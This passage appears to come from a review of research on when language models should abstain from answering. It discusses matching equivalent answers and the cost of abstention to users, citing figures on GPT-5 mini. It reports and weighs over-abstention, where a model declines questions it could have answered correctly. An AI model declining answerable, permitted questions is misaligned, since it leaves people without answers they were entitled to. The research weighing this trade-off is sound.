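When a question has several correct answers, a better comparison between samples can prevent needless abstention. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest matching two answers if they are equally correct, so "London" and "Paris" match in reply to "Tell me a European capital." They propose this rule for grading, but it could also be used for the match count. The ten samples would then agree and the system would answer. However, the person or model comparing the answers has to recognise that both are correct, and a model that makes the same factual errors as the one being tested could get this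 wrong.

### The cost to users

An assistant that often declines is less useful to people who want answers. I-CALM reduced GPT-5 mini's correct answers from 45 to 36 per 100 questions, and the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested also lowered every model's number of correct answers.

Zong and colleagues reply that lower coverage isn't necessarily a drawback if the model mostly holds back wrong answers. In the second stage of their test, GPT-5 mini held back 44 answers per 100, of which about 9 were correct and 35 wrong. By this rough estimate, holding them back is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. A wrong drug dose surely does that much harm, but a wrong film title may not, because someone trying to remember the title can check a suggestion in seconds.

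Instead of abstaining, an assistant could show its less certain answers with a warning, but Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore such warnings, and withholding the answer may be better for them. The assistant could also abstain first and guess only if asked. GPT-5 mini was right about one time in five when it guessed after abstaining, compared with nearly two thirds of the time when it chose to answer.
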